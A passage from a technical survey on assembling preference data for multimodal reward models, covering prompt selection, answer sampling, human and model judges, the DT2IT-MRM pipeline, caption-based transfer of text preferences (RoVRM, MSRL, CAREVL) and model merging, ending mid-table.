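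Zhang, Yu and colleagues selected MM-RLHF's prompts from a pool of 10 million examples, some of them from VLFeedback. When they resampled the pool to include more long-answer questions, they counted an answer as long if GPT-4o used more than 128 characters, or about twenty words. The category therefore includes both two-sentence replies and pages of reasoning, so matching its share to a target gives little information about how long the answers are.

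The data also has no follow-up requests, because conversations were split into single exchanges. Even the safety portion includes requests for descriptions, with 500 prompts that each pair a manipulated image with one of ten rewordings of "Please describe this image". Sampling by visual similarity gives variety but doesn't ensure that the images match the intended use, so a kind of image that users rarely send may make up as much of the data as one they send every day.

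A developer can instead choose sources to fill known gaps. *InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward* (Zang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) combines public preference datasets with new pairs on charts, textbook diagrams, geometry, tables of numbers, medical images and video. It also adds its own prompts for instruction following. This mix covers many more domains than a hallucination dataset, but most of the new image prompts come from academic question sets with known answers. The paper's tables list the sources without their sizes, so another developer can't use them to calculate importance weights.

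*Skywork-VL Reward* (Wang, Chris and colleagues, 2025) describes a model meant to judge long reasoning as well as ordinary answers. The training data combines two public multimodal datasets, LLaVA-Critic and RLAIF-V, and a text-only dataset with about 50,000 newly collected human-labelled comparisons on scientific problems. Mathematics makes up 35% of the new data, physics 25%, chemistry 20% and biology 15%. That is a lot of academic science for a general assistant, though it may suit a tutoring product.

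The finished model scored 61.0% on reasoning in VL-RewardBench. Wang, Chris and colleagues had started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which scored 63.0% when they tested it as a judge. On hallucination, the finished model scored 80.0% and the starting model scored 42.0%. Without a version trained on everything except the science problems, nobody can tell how much those problems helped. But collecting pairs on a task clearly doesn't guarantee a better score on that task's benchmark.

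Public comparison websites have the most realistic prompts, because users bring their own images and questions. *WildVision* (Lu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) gathered 8,076 votes in 102 days. Users most often asked the models to recognise, describe or analyse something, and entertainment was the most common subject of the images. The average prompt was 31 tokens long and the average answer 109. Chou and colleagues' log included coding, web design, handwriting and diagram requests that were missing from WildVision's conversations, so two websites of the same type can attract different requests.

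Asking for votes changes the mix of prompts again. On Chatbot Arena, people could talk to one model or compare two anonymous ones. The comparisons had more captioning, humour and creative writing, while the ordinary conversations had more homework, coding and diagrams. Chou and colleagues suspect that people in ordinary conversations wanted free help with everyday work. A developer who trains on the votes therefore gets more captioning than users ask for in ordinary conversations.

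Turning votes into preference pairs adds to this imbalance. A vote against both answers can't become a pair because it doesn't show which answer is better, and users voted this way in 31% of homework comparisons but only 11% of captioning comparisons. Chou and colleagues also list medicine, maps and other geospatial uses, and visual assistance as gaps. They think most of their users work in science and technology.

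### Choosing the answers

Good prompts don't always produce useful pairs. Suppose a vision-language model answers a question correctly with probability p. If the developer samples four answers, the chance that they are all correct or all wrong is:

p⁴ + (1 − p)⁴

If a model answers a question four times independently, with probability p of being right each time, the chance of getting no pair with one right and one wrong answer is 12.5% at p = 0.5 but 66% at p = 0.9. Very hard questions have the same problem as easy ones. Discarding every question that yields no such pair would leave a dataset concentrated on medium difficulty, whatever mix of difficulties was intended.

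Using several models to write the answers makes disagreement more likely and exposes the reward model to more kinds of error. *VLFeedback* sampled at least four models for each prompt from a pool of 12. The drawback is that an answer's label can then be predicted from which model wrote it. GPT-4V, which was also the judge, gave its own answers an average score of 4.70 out of 5 and those of the weakest model 2.35.

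*VLFeedback* also trained Qwen-VL-Chat with DPO on pairs in which the answer from GPT-4V, the strongest writer, was always the chosen one, regardless of the label. The score on the perception part of MME, a test of visual skills, fell from 1,439 to 1,210, while training on the actual labels raised it to 1,540. Always preferring GPT-4V's style had made the model worse at following instructions in the narrow sense, because it learned to write detailed answers even when the prompt demanded a particular format.

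Zang and colleagues had a similar problem because their chosen and rejected answers came from different sources. For general and text-rich prompts, they took the chosen answer from an instruction-tuning dataset and the rejected answer from their own model, InternLM-XComposer2.5. *DT2IT-MRM* criticises this data for the same style clue, since one model wrote all the rejected answers. Zang and colleagues removed pairs in which the chosen answer was much longer, but this leaves clues other than length.

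A compromise is to generate answers with many models across the dataset but use only one model for each prompt. This gives a variety of errors without differences in style between models hinting at which answer is better.

If the developer knows which model the reward model will score, that model's answers are the most relevant. Li, Fan and colleagues retrained their linear layer on captions sampled from the model whose captions it would rank, labelled by automatic checks. Captions picked with the new layer scored 5.1 points lower than the model's ordinary captions on CHAIR, which measures how often captions mention objects that aren't in the image. But the new layer was less accurate on VL-RewardBench than the version trained on edited captions. The experiment covered captions rather than questions, but it suggests a risk in choosing answers to suit a benchmark.

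Injected errors are cheaper to produce than natural ones, and they let the developer control exactly what differs between answers. Li, Fan and colleagues compared the two using 15,000 pairs of each and a frozen vision-language model. Reward models trained on their edited captions beat those trained on RLAIF-V's naturally sampled answers by 3 to 4 points on Multimodal RewardBench and 2 to 5 on VL-RewardBench. When they trained the whole model on the same RLAIF-V pairs, its accuracy rose by 11 points to 61.3%, roughly matching the frozen model trained on edits. Natural answers differ in many ways at once, and a linear layer on top of a frozen model may be too simple to pick out the differences that matter. The advantage of injected errors may therefore be much smaller for ordinary reward models, where most of the network is trained.

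The size of the difference between answers also matters. When the model's scores for a pair differ by 4, the pair's weight in the training update (1 − P) is 0.018, compared with 0.45 when the scores differ by 0.2. Pairs with an obvious winner therefore soon contribute much less to training than close pairs. *DT2IT-MRM* argues that the InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward data and MMPR contain mostly strong preferences, and that training on such data takes many more pairs and tends to overfit.

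Close pairs are harder to label, though, so some developers widen the difference. When several answers in MM-RLHF were equally good, annotators added errors to make a worse one, and when all were equally poor, they wrote a correct one. Wang, Chris and colleagues trained a preliminary reward model and used it to find pairs in which the chosen answer scored poorly or only slightly above the rejected one. GPT-4o then rewrote the chosen answers in those pairs. Widening the difference makes the labels more reliable, but it removes the slight differences that best-of-n depends on, and using GPT-4o for the rewrites risks teaching the reward model to recognise GPT-4o's writing.

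For 53% of their science data, one model described the image in words and a text-only reasoning model solved the problem from that description. The solver couldn't see any detail the description left out, so these answers may contain unusually many errors from missing visual information and too few from misreading an image directly.

### Human and model labels

Human labels are slow to collect. More than 50 annotators and eight experts worked on MM-RLHF for two months. Each long-answer question about an image took over eight minutes on average, or about 1,280 hours for all 9,575 questions of that type. In VLFeedback, having GPT-4V score four answers on three criteria cost about $0.004, and the paper's cost table lists $0.50 per sample for the human labels in LLaVA-RLHF.

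On average, GPT-4V's labels seemed about as good as a person's. In a sample of 200 comparisons from VLFeedback, GPT-4V agreed with human annotators 76% of the time, as often as the annotators agreed with each other. On Chatbot Arena, experts agreed with users on 72% of comparisons and with other experts on 77%, excluding ties.

If every comparison had a right answer and labellers made independent mistakes, 76% agreement would mean each labeller was right about 86% of the time. A majority of three would then be right about 95% of the time. Extra labels help less when people want different things or when all the labellers share a bias. In the statistical model that Chou and colleagues fitted, for example, the effect of length on users' votes was 0.46 for captioning and 0.19 for homework. They suspect that when both models describe a picture adequately, users choose by style.

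Average agreement also hides errors on particular tasks. In one VLFeedback pair, the question was whether a clock with a white frame hung on the wall. One answer correctly gave the clock's location, and the other said there was none. GPT-4V failed to detect the clock and labelled the second answer as better, but every human annotator disagreed. It also gave both answers full marks for helpfulness, though they contradicted each other.

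A reference answer would have caught this mistake, because the judge would not have had to find the clock unaided. For mathematics and some instruction-following prompts, Zang and colleagues used programs instead of a judge to compare each answer with a known solution. These programs can't distinguish sound reasoning from a lucky guess, and few requests to describe or explain something have a single correct answer to compare against.

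Reference answers don't help when the question is faulty. Zhang, Yu and colleagues describe a geometry problem that didn't give enough information to find the requested length. GPT-4o gave its highest rank to an answer that attempted the calculation anyway, while the human annotators recognised that the problem had no solution. The researchers see this as one of the main reasons to pay for human labels. People can also reject every answer and write a better one, which a judge that only ranks answers cannot do.

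The way a judge compares answers affects both the number of calls needed and the bias in its judgments. A listwise judge scores all the answers to a prompt in one call, which can make small differences easier to detect, but the order of the answers may influence the scores. A pointwise judge scores each answer in a separate call, so order has no effect, but it may apply a slightly different standard each time. A pairwise judge has to compare every pair in both orders to reveal any order bias. For four answers, that takes 12 calls, while pointwise scoring takes four and listwise scoring takes one.

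Judging a pair of answers in both orders can help evaluate the judge or label the pair. *Beyond Reward Scoring* (2026) averages a judge's accuracy over the two orders, which is fair for evaluation. But if the two verdicts contradict each other, their average isn't a useful label, so the developer should discard the pair or ask someone else to judge it.

### The *DT2IT-MRM* pipeline

*DT2IT-MRM* combines several of these choices in one pipeline, which produced the 337,000 question-and-instruction pairs behind its results in the earlier sections. It has five steps:

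1. Collect prompts with reference answers from 17 existing datasets. They cover questions about photographs, charts, documents and maps, problems in science and mathematics, and safety.
2. For each prompt, pick one of six models at random and sample several answers from it. The pool includes GPT-5-chat, GPT-4o mini and two sizes each of Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3.5.
3. Have GPT-5.2 score all the answers together, with the reference answer available.
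4. If all the answers score badly, have a randomly chosen proprietary model write a better one with the help of the reference. If all score well, add noise to the image and have the original model answer again.
5. Have GPT-5.2 score every answer separately, and keep a pair only if both rounds of scoring put the same answer ahead.

In both rounds of scoring, GPT-5.2 writes its own answer to the prompt and then assigns weights to accuracy, helpfulness, completeness, language quality, creativity and ethics. It marks every answer from 0 to 10 on each criterion, and the overall score is the weighted average. Suppose the weights for a chart question are 0.5 for accuracy, 0.2 for helpfulness, 0.2 for completeness and 0.1 for language quality. An answer with marks of 9, 8, 6 and 8, in that order, scores 8.1, and a fuller but less accurate one with marks of 4, 7, 9 and 9 scores 6.1.

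The paper trained a reward model on the data available after each stage of scoring.

| Data | Pairs | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench | MM-RLHF-RewardBench | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers scored together | 355,000 | 74.7 | 76.4 | 77.1 | 76.1 |
| With better or worse answers added | 405,000 | 75.6 | 77.2 | 79.4 | 76.9 |
| With separate scores required to agree | 337,000 | 77.7 | 78.8 | 81.2 | 78.7 |

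Adding better and worse answers raised overall accuracy by 0.8 points, or about 49 test pairs. This also added 50,000 pairs to the dataset, but size probably explains little of the gain, because it mattered little in the earlier comparison of datasets. If the two reward models disagreed on 10% of the test pairs, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.4 points, half the gain. That estimate leaves out any variation between training runs.

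The agreement rule removed 68,000 pairs and raised accuracy by another 1.8 points, more than the extra answers did. *DT2IT-MRM* attributes this gain to removing order bias and unreliable labels. Asking the same judge twice would remove some random errors even if order had no effect, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. A control could score all the answers together twice, with their order shuffled, and apply the same rule.

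The rule tends to remove more of the close pairs than of the clear ones, and the close pairs it keeps have less reliable labels. Suppose each round of scoring ranks a clear pair correctly 95% of the time and a close pair 60% of the time, with independent errors in the two rounds. The rule would keep 90% of the clear pairs, with 99.7% of them labeled correctly, and 52% of the close pairs, with 69% of them labeled correctly. If GPT-5.2 misreads an image in the same way both times, the pair passes the test with a wrong label.

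### What one judge and borrowed prompts leave out

All the labels in the pipeline depend on how GPT-5.2 judges answers, including how it weighs accuracy against completeness or style. The reference answers reduce this problem on factual questions, but they help less when two answers are both correct and users would prefer one. Without references, GPT-5.2 was only slightly better than guessing on the general preference pairs in Multimodal RewardBench and the hard general pairs in VL-RewardBench, which suggests it is a poor substitute for users' judgment on open-ended requests. Adding a second judge from another company would reveal some of GPT-5.2's idiosyncrasies, but not the biases the two judges share.

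This weakness is hard to notice because few of the prompts are open-ended. They come from datasets whose questions usually have short, checkable answers, such as GQA for photographs, ChartQA for charts and Geometry3K for geometry. None of the 17 sources is a collection of creative writing, coding requests or ordinary conversations. GPT-5.2 is instructed to give full marks for creativity when the question doesn't call for any, so on most of these prompts both answers get the same creativity score.

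Collecting more answers to the same prompts, or using a better judge, wouldn't add the missing code pairs or the world knowledge that *DT2IT-MRM* says its data also lacks. A developer could keep the five steps but replace the prompts with ones sampled from the target log, favoring the tasks that the audit found missing. Many of those prompts would have no reference answer, and human labels would be most valuable for these.

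## Reusing text preferences with captions as a bridge

Preference data for text-only language models are plentiful. UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, has four answers to each of 64,000 instructions, or more than 340,000 preference pairs. Other text datasets cover mathematics, code, safety and ordinary conversations. Some image datasets are as large, but their prompts or labels are often narrower. If a multimodal reward model could learn from text what makes an answer good, developers would need image data mainly to teach it how answers relate to pictures.

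Text preference pairs differ from the multimodal target in two ways. Their prompts don't ask about pictures, which *RoVRM* calls the task gap, and their inputs contain no images, which it calls the modality gap.

### What text teaches without images

To measure how well text preferences work alone, Zhang, Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on one text-only dataset at a time and tested it on the image benchmarks. The table gives the range of accuracy, in per cent, for the four text-only datasets with published category scores. The last column gives the range for RLAIF-V, MMPR and the R1-Reward data, except in mathematics, where it covers only MMPR and the R1-Reward data.

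| Test category | Text-only datasets | Multimodal datasets |
|---|---|---|
| VL-RewardBench: hallucination | 57.6–62.6 | 78.4–95.5 |
| VL-RewardBench: general | 56.9–75.5 | 71.7–80.0 |
| Multimodal RewardBench: general preference | 57.3–65.6 | 49.2–62.4 |
| Multimodal RewardBench: general correctness | 62.4–68.9 | 61.2–67.3 |
| Multimodal RewardBench: knowledge | 64.4–67.8 | 59.2–68.4 |
| Multimodal RewardBench: mathematics | 72.8–76.7 | 75.1–79.0 |
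| Multimodal RewardBench: social bias | 60.2–94.7 | 38.2–97.7 |

Text-only training was weakest on hallucination, as expected, since its pairs never require checking an answer against a picture. On general preference, however, all four text-only datasets beat both RLAIF-V and MMPR. One of the four consists of the 63,000 UltraFeedback pairs with the largest difference in quality. The model trained on them scored about 8 points higher than the RLAIF-V model on general preference but about 30 points lower on hallucination, which is a good reason to combine the two datasets.

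Zhang, Yang and colleagues credit the safety and mathematics content of the text data for the high scores in those categories. The social-bias scores are hard to interpret, because answer length alone can decide many of those pairs. The mathematics scores are more convincing but may not extend to visual reasoning. The paper's VL-RewardBench reasoning scores for the text-only datasets look wrong, since each equals the average of the hallucination and general scores, to within rounding. The overall scores in another table imply that the real reasoning scores were between about 41% and 60%.

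Text data can also produce a poor reward model. SHP has 348,000 pairs, but the model trained on it scored 35.9% on VL-RewardBench and 55.9% on Multimodal RewardBench. Zhang, Yang and colleagues suspect that SHP lacks variety or is of poor quality.

Transfer was no better in the other direction, as adding multimodal pairs to the text-only training data didn't improve the model on two text benchmarks. Language models without vision did better on both, so Zhang, Yang and colleagues recommend a separate reward model for requests without images.

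### *RoVRM*'s three stages

*RoVRM*, posted in 2024 and published at AAAI in 2025, combines UltraFeedback with RLAIF-V. It starts from LLaVA-1.5-7B and trains a scalar reward model in three stages, using a Bradley-Terry loss or its extension to rankings of several answers.

1. The text stage uses UltraFeedback, so the model learns general preferences between answers.
2. The caption stage uses caption-substituted preferences made from RLAIF-V, whose prompts and answers concern pictures.
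3. The image stage uses the RLAIF-V pairs with their real images.

Training moves from text to captions, which changes only the task, and then from captions to images, which changes only the modality. The learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the model's weights, is 20 times lower in the caption and image stages than in the text stage. This makes the later stages less likely to erase what the model learned from text.

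Training on the data in sequence worked better than mixing it. On LLaVA-Bench (called LLaVA-in-the-Wild in earlier sections), answers chosen by the three-stage model scored 82.0. Mixing all the data into a single stage gave 74.1, barely above the 73.6 for a reward model trained only on images, and merging two neighbouring stages gave about 77. The researchers think the mixtures did worse because the right proportions are hard to find, though the single-stage version also lacked the change in learning rate.

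### Choosing text pairs by their gradients

Some text preferences may conflict with the image task. For example, a text dataset might reward long essays when most image questions need a short answer. *RoVRM* therefore selects the text preference pairs that seem closest to the next stage's data, based on how each pair would change the model.

The gradient of the loss on a pair has one number for each trainable weight, which measures how a small change in that weight would affect the loss. Training on two pairs with similar gradients changes the model in similar ways, even if one pair is about cooking and the other about a photograph. To calculate useful gradients, the researchers first train a preliminary reward model on 5,000 pairs, 2,000 from the data they are choosing from and 3,000 from the data they want to match. They then multiply each gradient by a random matrix to compress it to 8,192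 numbers, which roughly preserves the distances between gradients.

Optimal transport measures how different two distributions are. Suppose two 5 kg piles of sand sit at positions 0 and 4 on a line, and we want 5 kg at position 1 and 5 kg at position 5. If work is weight times distance, moving each pile one step takes 5 × 1 + 5 × 1 = 10 units of work. Sending the first pile to position 5 and the second to position 1 takes 5 × 5 + 5 × 3 = 40. The optimal transport distance is the least work any plan requires, which here is 10.

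For a candidate pair i with gradient g_i, *RoVRM* averages this distance over m = 5,000 pairs from the next stage:

c_i = (1/m) × Σ_j OT(g_i, g_j)

OT(g_i, g_j) = min over plans γ of ∫ C(z, z′) dγ(z, z′)

Here γ is a plan for moving one gradient's mass onto the other's, and C(z, z′) is the cost of moving a unit of mass from z to z′, which *RoVRM* measures with straight-line distance. *RoVRM* keeps the pairs with the lowest c_i. It works backwards from the image data, choosing 10,000 caption pairs to match that data and then 20,000 text pairs to match those caption pairs.

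*RoVRM* doesn't specify how its formula represents each gradient as a distribution. If each gradient were a single point, there would be only one possible transport plan, and the transport distance would equal the straight-line distance. The paper reports different results for the two distances, so its code must use some other distribution. Anyone reimplementing the method would need to check the code.

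The table compares ways of choosing the text and caption pairs. The scores are for LLaVA-1.5-7B on LLaVA-Bench, either with the best of eight sampled answers or after reinforcement learning with the reward model.

| Selection method | Best-of-8 | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| No text or caption data | 73.6 | 72.8 |
| Random selection | 77.2 | 74.2 |
| All text and caption data | 80.6 | 75.2 |
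| Kullback-Leibler divergence | 75.4 | 72.2 |
| Straight-line distance | 76.6 | 74.3 |
| Cosine similarity | 78.9 | 75.1 |
| Optimal transport | 82.0 | 78.3 |

Optimal transport did best, but two of the other measures did no better than random selection with best-of-8, so gradient features don't guarantee a useful selection. With best-of-8, using all the data came within 1.4 points of optimal transport, so the main benefit of selection was needing fewer pairs for the final training. Selection helped more in reinforcement learning, where the trained model's hallucination rate on the AMBER test was 23.4% with selected data and 32.2% with all the data.

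Selection took about 51 GPU-hours, assuming the published times are elapsed times on one or eight GPUs.

The size of the original text dataset had a modest effect. Alpaca, a set of 10,000 text pairs, gave 80.6 with best-of-8, compared with 82.0 for UltraFeedback. A set of 44,000 pairs about helpfulness gave 79.3. Combining all three gave 82.5 with best-of-8 but lowered the score after reinforcement learning from 78.3 to 77.9.

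### What each stage adds

*RoVRM* also removed the text and caption stages one at a time. The table adds MM-Instruct, a second set of image requests, scored by the percentage of wins against LLaVA-1.5-13B, excluding ties.

| Reward model | LLaVA-Bench, best-of-8 | MM-Instruct, best-of-8 | LLaVA-Bench, reinforcement learning | MM-Instruct, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7 | 46.2 | 66.7 | 46.2 |
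| Images only | 73.6 | 57.7 | 72.8 | 51.1 |
| Text, captions and images | 82.0 | 61.9 | 78.3 | 58.7 |
| Captions and images, no text | 71.3 | 59.5 | 73.0 | 51.9 |
| Text and images, no captions | 78.0 | 54.8 | 76.1 | 55.6 |

Without the text stage, the reward model did about as well as one trained only on images. The caption pairs have the same prompts, answers and labels as the image pairs, so by themselves they add little to the image stage. They seem to help by connecting the text preferences to the image task. With best-of-8 on MM-Instruct, a model trained on text preferences without the captions did worse than one trained without any text preferences.

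The text stage may help because RLAIF-V's labels reflect only factual accuracy. UltraFeedback's labels reflect other qualities, such as usefulness, which also matter in open-ended requests about images. If so, the text covers qualities missing from the image labels as well as making up for a shortage of preference pairs. Adding text to an image dataset that already had good labels for helpfulness would test this explanation.

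LLaVA-Bench has only 60 requests, too few to support fine distinctions, and GPT-4 scores the answers. The human evaluation supports the overall method more firmly. Across both sets of requests, evaluators preferred the answers chosen with *RoVRM* in 60 cases and those chosen with the image-only reward model in 35, with 64 ties. If the two were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur about 1.3% of the time.

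The gains also depended on which model wrote the answers. For the later LLaVA-NeXT-7B, *RoVRM* raised the best-of-8 score on LLaVA-Bench from 99.1 with the image-only reward model to 106.1. For the 13-billion-parameter version, the score rose only from 100.8 to 102.4.

In *RoVRM*, training on 5,000 visual pairs after the text stage worked about as well as training on 83,000 without it, which is the paper's most useful result for a developer with little image data. In these small experiments, the researchers used the whole visual set instead of selecting from its captioned version. With no visual pairs, the text-trained reward model gave worse results, particularly in reinforcement learning. In best-of-8, the reward model only chooses among answers the vision-language model has already written. During reinforcement learning, the vision-language model has many chances to learn answers that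 the reward model overrates, so a reward model that can't reliably check an image does more damage.

The tests measure hallucination and general helpfulness. They have no separate scores for charts, documents or mathematics, so they don't show how well the reward model would do on specialised tasks.

### Scaling up with *MSRL*

Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *MSRL*, applied the same idea to generative reward models. The text dataset they used has about a million labelled pairs, though they trained on a random 400,000 of them. Their main model starts from InternVL3.5-8B and goes through four steps:

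1. Text: the model learns to write judgments from 40,000 examples with written reasons, then practises on the 400,000 text pairs with reinforcement learning. It earns one point for a correct verdict and one for following the required format.
2. Captions: the model continues reinforcement learning on about 20,000 preference examples in which GPT-5's captions replace the images or videos. It earns an extra 0.2 for naming the type of task, such as image understanding or video generation.
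3. Distillation: the caption-trained model writes several judgments of an example, using its caption. The researchers discard judgments that disagree with the majority or break the format, and keep the most confident of the rest. They then train the model to produce the caption and that judgment when it receives the actual image.
4. Images: the model does reinforcement learning on about 20,000 multimodal examples with the original images and videos.

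The distillation step needs no preference labels because it uses the majority verdict instead. This step teaches the model to connect an image with the reasoning it already does well from a caption. But if the caption leaves out an important detail, the verdict may be wrong, and the model then learns to repeat the mistake when it judges from the image.

The table shows VL-RewardBench accuracy for the full method, for versions with one step removed, and for an ordinary generative reward model trained on the same multimodal data.

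| Version | General | Hallucination | Reasoning | Macro average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary generative reward model | 57.2 | 74.5 | 68.2 | 66.6 |
| *MSRL*, all steps | 75.4 | 78.2 | 74.2 | 75.9 |
| Without text | 62.7 | 73.4 | 70.2 | 68.8 |
| Without captions | 73.2 | 76.3 | 73.5 | 74.3 |
| Without distillation | 72.4 | 75.8 | 72.0 | 73.4 |
| Without images | 70.8 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 72.6 |

The rise from 66.6% to 75.9% isn't due to text data alone, because *MSRL* also used reinforcement learning to train its model to reason, while the ordinary model learned only to output verdicts. A fairer comparison, between the full method and the version without text, still shows a gain of 7.1 points, although that version also lacks the examples with written reasons. The general category improved by almost 13 points, compared with 4 to 5 in the others. This fits the results for text-only datasets,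 which were also better for teaching general preferences than hallucination detection.

The version without the image step still beat the ordinary model by 6 points. It did use multimodal preference data, though, because the labels in the caption step came from judgments about images and videos.

On Multimodal RewardBench, the average over four groups of categories rose from 76.2% to 80.5%. Safety rose from 84.3% to 96.4%, which accounts for about 3.0 of the 4.3 points. Part of that gain only recovered an earlier loss, because InternVL3.5-8B scored 90.6% on safety before any preference training. The group that combines general and reasoning tasks fell slightly, from 65.7% to 64.2%, so the large general gain on VL-RewardBench didn't carry over.

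Stronger judges than *MSRL* were available. Wang, Huo and colleagues list Gemini 3 Pro at 91.1% on Multimodal RewardBench, though at 73.4% it scored slightly lower than *MSRL* on VL-RewardBench. Weighted by number of pairs, *MSRL*'s VL-RewardBench score is about 76.8%, compared with 83.5% for *DT2IT-MRM*.

### Forgetting the text preferences

When a neural network trains on new data, it can lose abilities it learned from earlier data, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Training on captions could therefore erase some of the judgment that the reward model learned from text. To prevent this, *MSRL* mixes some of the old text pairs into the caption training, a method called experience replay.

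The supplement to *MSRL* compares different mixtures. The test is a version of VL-RewardBench in which GPT-5's captions replace the images.

| Caption pairs per text pair | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Captions only | 74.6 |
| 1 | 73.8 |
| 2 | 74.2 |
| 4 | 75.5 |
| 5 | 75.2 |

Training on captions alone beat two of the four mixtures and trailed the best by only 0.9 points, or about 11 of the benchmark's 1,247 pairs. With a single result for each mixture, that gap could easily be noise, so the results don't support the supplement's claim of a clear degradation without text pairs. The supplement favours four caption pairs per text pair, while the main experiments used five.

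The test also doesn't measure forgetting directly. A better experiment would measure the model's accuracy on held-out text preferences before and after the caption stage, with and without replay. If accuracy fell only without replay, the case for replay would be much stronger.

### Training on understanding and generation together

Almost half the examples in *MSRL*'s image step concern generated images or videos, because the model has to judge those as well as written answers. Wang, Zang and colleagues (2025), in *Unified Reward Model for Multimodal Understanding and Generation*, had earlier trained a single model, UnifiedReward, to judge both. They took preferences from other visual tasks rather than from text.

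| Task | Comparisons | Individual scores |
|---|---|---|
| Written answers about images | 25,000 | 25,000 |
| Generated images | 36,000 | 32,700 |
| Written answers about videos | 17,000 | 34,000 |
| Generated videos | 10,000 | 56,600 |

The comparisons include text-to-image preferences as judgments between two pictures, the form that worked better in *DT2IT-MRM*. For individual scores, Wang, Zang and colleagues kept each dataset's own scale and adjusted the instructions to match. They expected training on image understanding to help with judging generated images, and training on judging images to help with video frames. They report that joint training produced substantial benefits across tasks.

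But only 21% of the data concerns written answers about images, and UnifiedReward's results on such answers are uneven. According to Wang, Huo and colleagues, it averaged 70.8% on VL-RewardBench, with 76.5% on general requests, but only 62.1% on Multimodal RewardBench. It scored 68.5% on visual question answering, while InternVL3.5-8B scored 83.4% without any preference training. The two models have different starting points, so this doesn't prove that joint training did harm, but it does show that one reward model can cover many tasks without being reliable on all of them. A developer who needs only written answers should compare joint training with training on the same number of extra pairs about written answers.

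### Merging a text reward model into a vision-language model

A developer can also transfer text preferences without training a new model. *Transferring Textual Preferences to Vision-Language Understanding through Model Merging* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) combines the weights of a text reward model with those of Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, a vision-language model. This is possible because both models derive from the language model Llama-3.1-8B, so their language layers have matching weights.

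One method they tried, task arithmetic, adds the changes that each model had made to the shared starting point:

merged = base + λ × (vision model − base) + λ × (reward model − base)

If a weight is 0.50 in the base model, 0.60 in the vision-language model and 0.45 in the reward model, then with λ = 1 the merged weight is 0.50 + 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.55. The merged model keeps the vision-language model's image encoder and the reward model's output layer, so it can take an image and return a score. Because the two sets of changes can interfere with each other, Li, Lin and colleagues also tested methods that drop some of the changes. DARE, for example, drops a random share and scales up the rest.

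The table gives results for a text reward model called Tulu-2.5-RM. TextVQA contains questions about text in images, and MMMU-Pro contains university-level problems. Both scores are the percentage of questions answered correctly when one of eight sampled answers is chosen for each question.

| Method | VL-RewardBench hallucination | VL-RewardBench reasoning | TextVQA | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
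| Random choice | 50.0 | 50.0 | 48.2 | 29.2 |
| Text reward model, question and answer only | 31.4 | 54.1 | 42.6 | 29.8 |
| Text reward model with a caption | 37.8 | 57.2 | 43.2 | 30.9 |
| Merged model without the image | 38.3 | 58.8 | 36.2 | 32.1 |
| Merged model with the image | 61.7 | 61.0 | 58.8 | 30.3 |

The merged model used the image on hallucination and TextVQA, where removing it lowered scores by more than 20 points. On MMMU-Pro, the image made no useful difference. Li, Lin and colleagues think the coherence of the written reasoning matters more there than visual detail.

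Merging takes little compute, with a few hours of CPU time and about 1.5 hours on a GPU to test the settings for each method, but it is less dependable than training. With another text reward model, Tulu-3-RM, four of the five merging methods scored between 28.3% and 45.8% on TextVQA, worse than random choice. The same merged models did well on VL-RewardBench, where three of them scored above 65% on hallucination.

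Choosing good settings is also difficult. Li, Lin and colleagues chose theirs using 400 pairs from RLAIF-V, and no setting scored above 58.0% on them. The margin of error for a sample of that size is almost 5 points, so the choice was partly luck. A larger validation set that matches the intended use would help, but collecting it would require some of the work that reusing text preferences is meant to avoid.

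### What captions leave out

A caption writer has to decide which details to record, usually without knowing which one will separate two answers. Suppose the caption contains the deciding evidence for a share s of the pairs, and the answers' wording gives no clue about the rest. The highest accuracy that any model could reach from the captions is:

s + (1 − s)/2

If s is 0.8, the limit is 90%. The other 20% of pairs can do harm during training. Their labels still mark one answer as better, but the input gives no reason why, so the model can lower its loss on them only by using patterns in the wording. Caption-substituted preferences can therefore teach a text-only shortcut. A mistaken caption is worse. If it describes a blue bus as red, the correct answer, "blue", contradicts the input, and the pair trains the model to disregard the input.

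Li, Lin and colleagues generated captions with Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, which received the question and described the image with it in mind. The captions still added only 0.6 points on TextVQA, where questions often depend on the exact wording of a sign or label, and left the text reward model below random choice. The score on hallucination was also below 50%, since a caption that doesn't mention a handbag doesn't establish whether the image contains one. Captions did better on MMMU-Pro. On a version that puts the question inside the image, they scored 23.4%, slightly above the best merged model's 22.7%.

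Better captions can retain much more information. *MSRL*'s models scored about 74% to 75% on the version of VL-RewardBench with GPT-5's captions, while Li, Lin and colleagues' text reward model scored 43.8% overall with weaker captions. The judges also differ, so this comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from caption quality.

Captions can also help to check labels. *From Captions to Rewards (CAREVL)* (Dai, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to judge pairs of answers about images, then used five text reward models to judge the same pairs from a caption. A pair went into the main training set if at least four of the five models matched GPT-4o's judgment. In the final data, 60,000 pairs met this standard and 15,000 did not.

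The researchers relabelled the remaining pairs before using them in a further round of training. If at least four of the five text models agreed on the opposite verdict to GPT-4o's, their label replaced it, even though only GPT-4o had seen the image. Otherwise, GPT-4o's label stood. If each text model were right 70% of the time and their errors were independent, at least four would be wrong on only 3% of pairs. But all five read the same caption, so a missing detail could mislead them all.

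Filtering pairs by vote raised overall accuracy on VL-RewardBench from 49.8% to 54.3% before the further round of training. Accuracy rose from 48.7% to 56.1% on general requests and from 46.5% to 49.8% on hallucination, but barely changed on reasoning (55.3% to 55.0%). Dai, Sun and colleagues suggest that short captions leave out what the text models need for reasoning problems, so few of those pairs pass the vote. A filter like this can therefore make a dataset more accurate while removing the tasks that are most needed.

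A developer can check for this problem by having a text-only judge label a sample of pairs with and without captions, then comparing its accuracy on each task. If the caption barely helps on charts, documents or counting questions, those pairs should keep their images.

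## Filtering and mixing datasets

Adding public data can often double the size of a preference dataset, but it may produce a worse reward model. *DT2IT-MRM* tested this with its initial 470,000 pairs, which combine its question-and-instruction pairs with its reformulated text-to-image preferences. It added RLAIF-V, VLFeedback, POVID, WildVision and MM-RLHF, first as published and then after cleaning. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

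| Training data | Pairs | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench | MM-RLHF-RewardBench | All test pairs |
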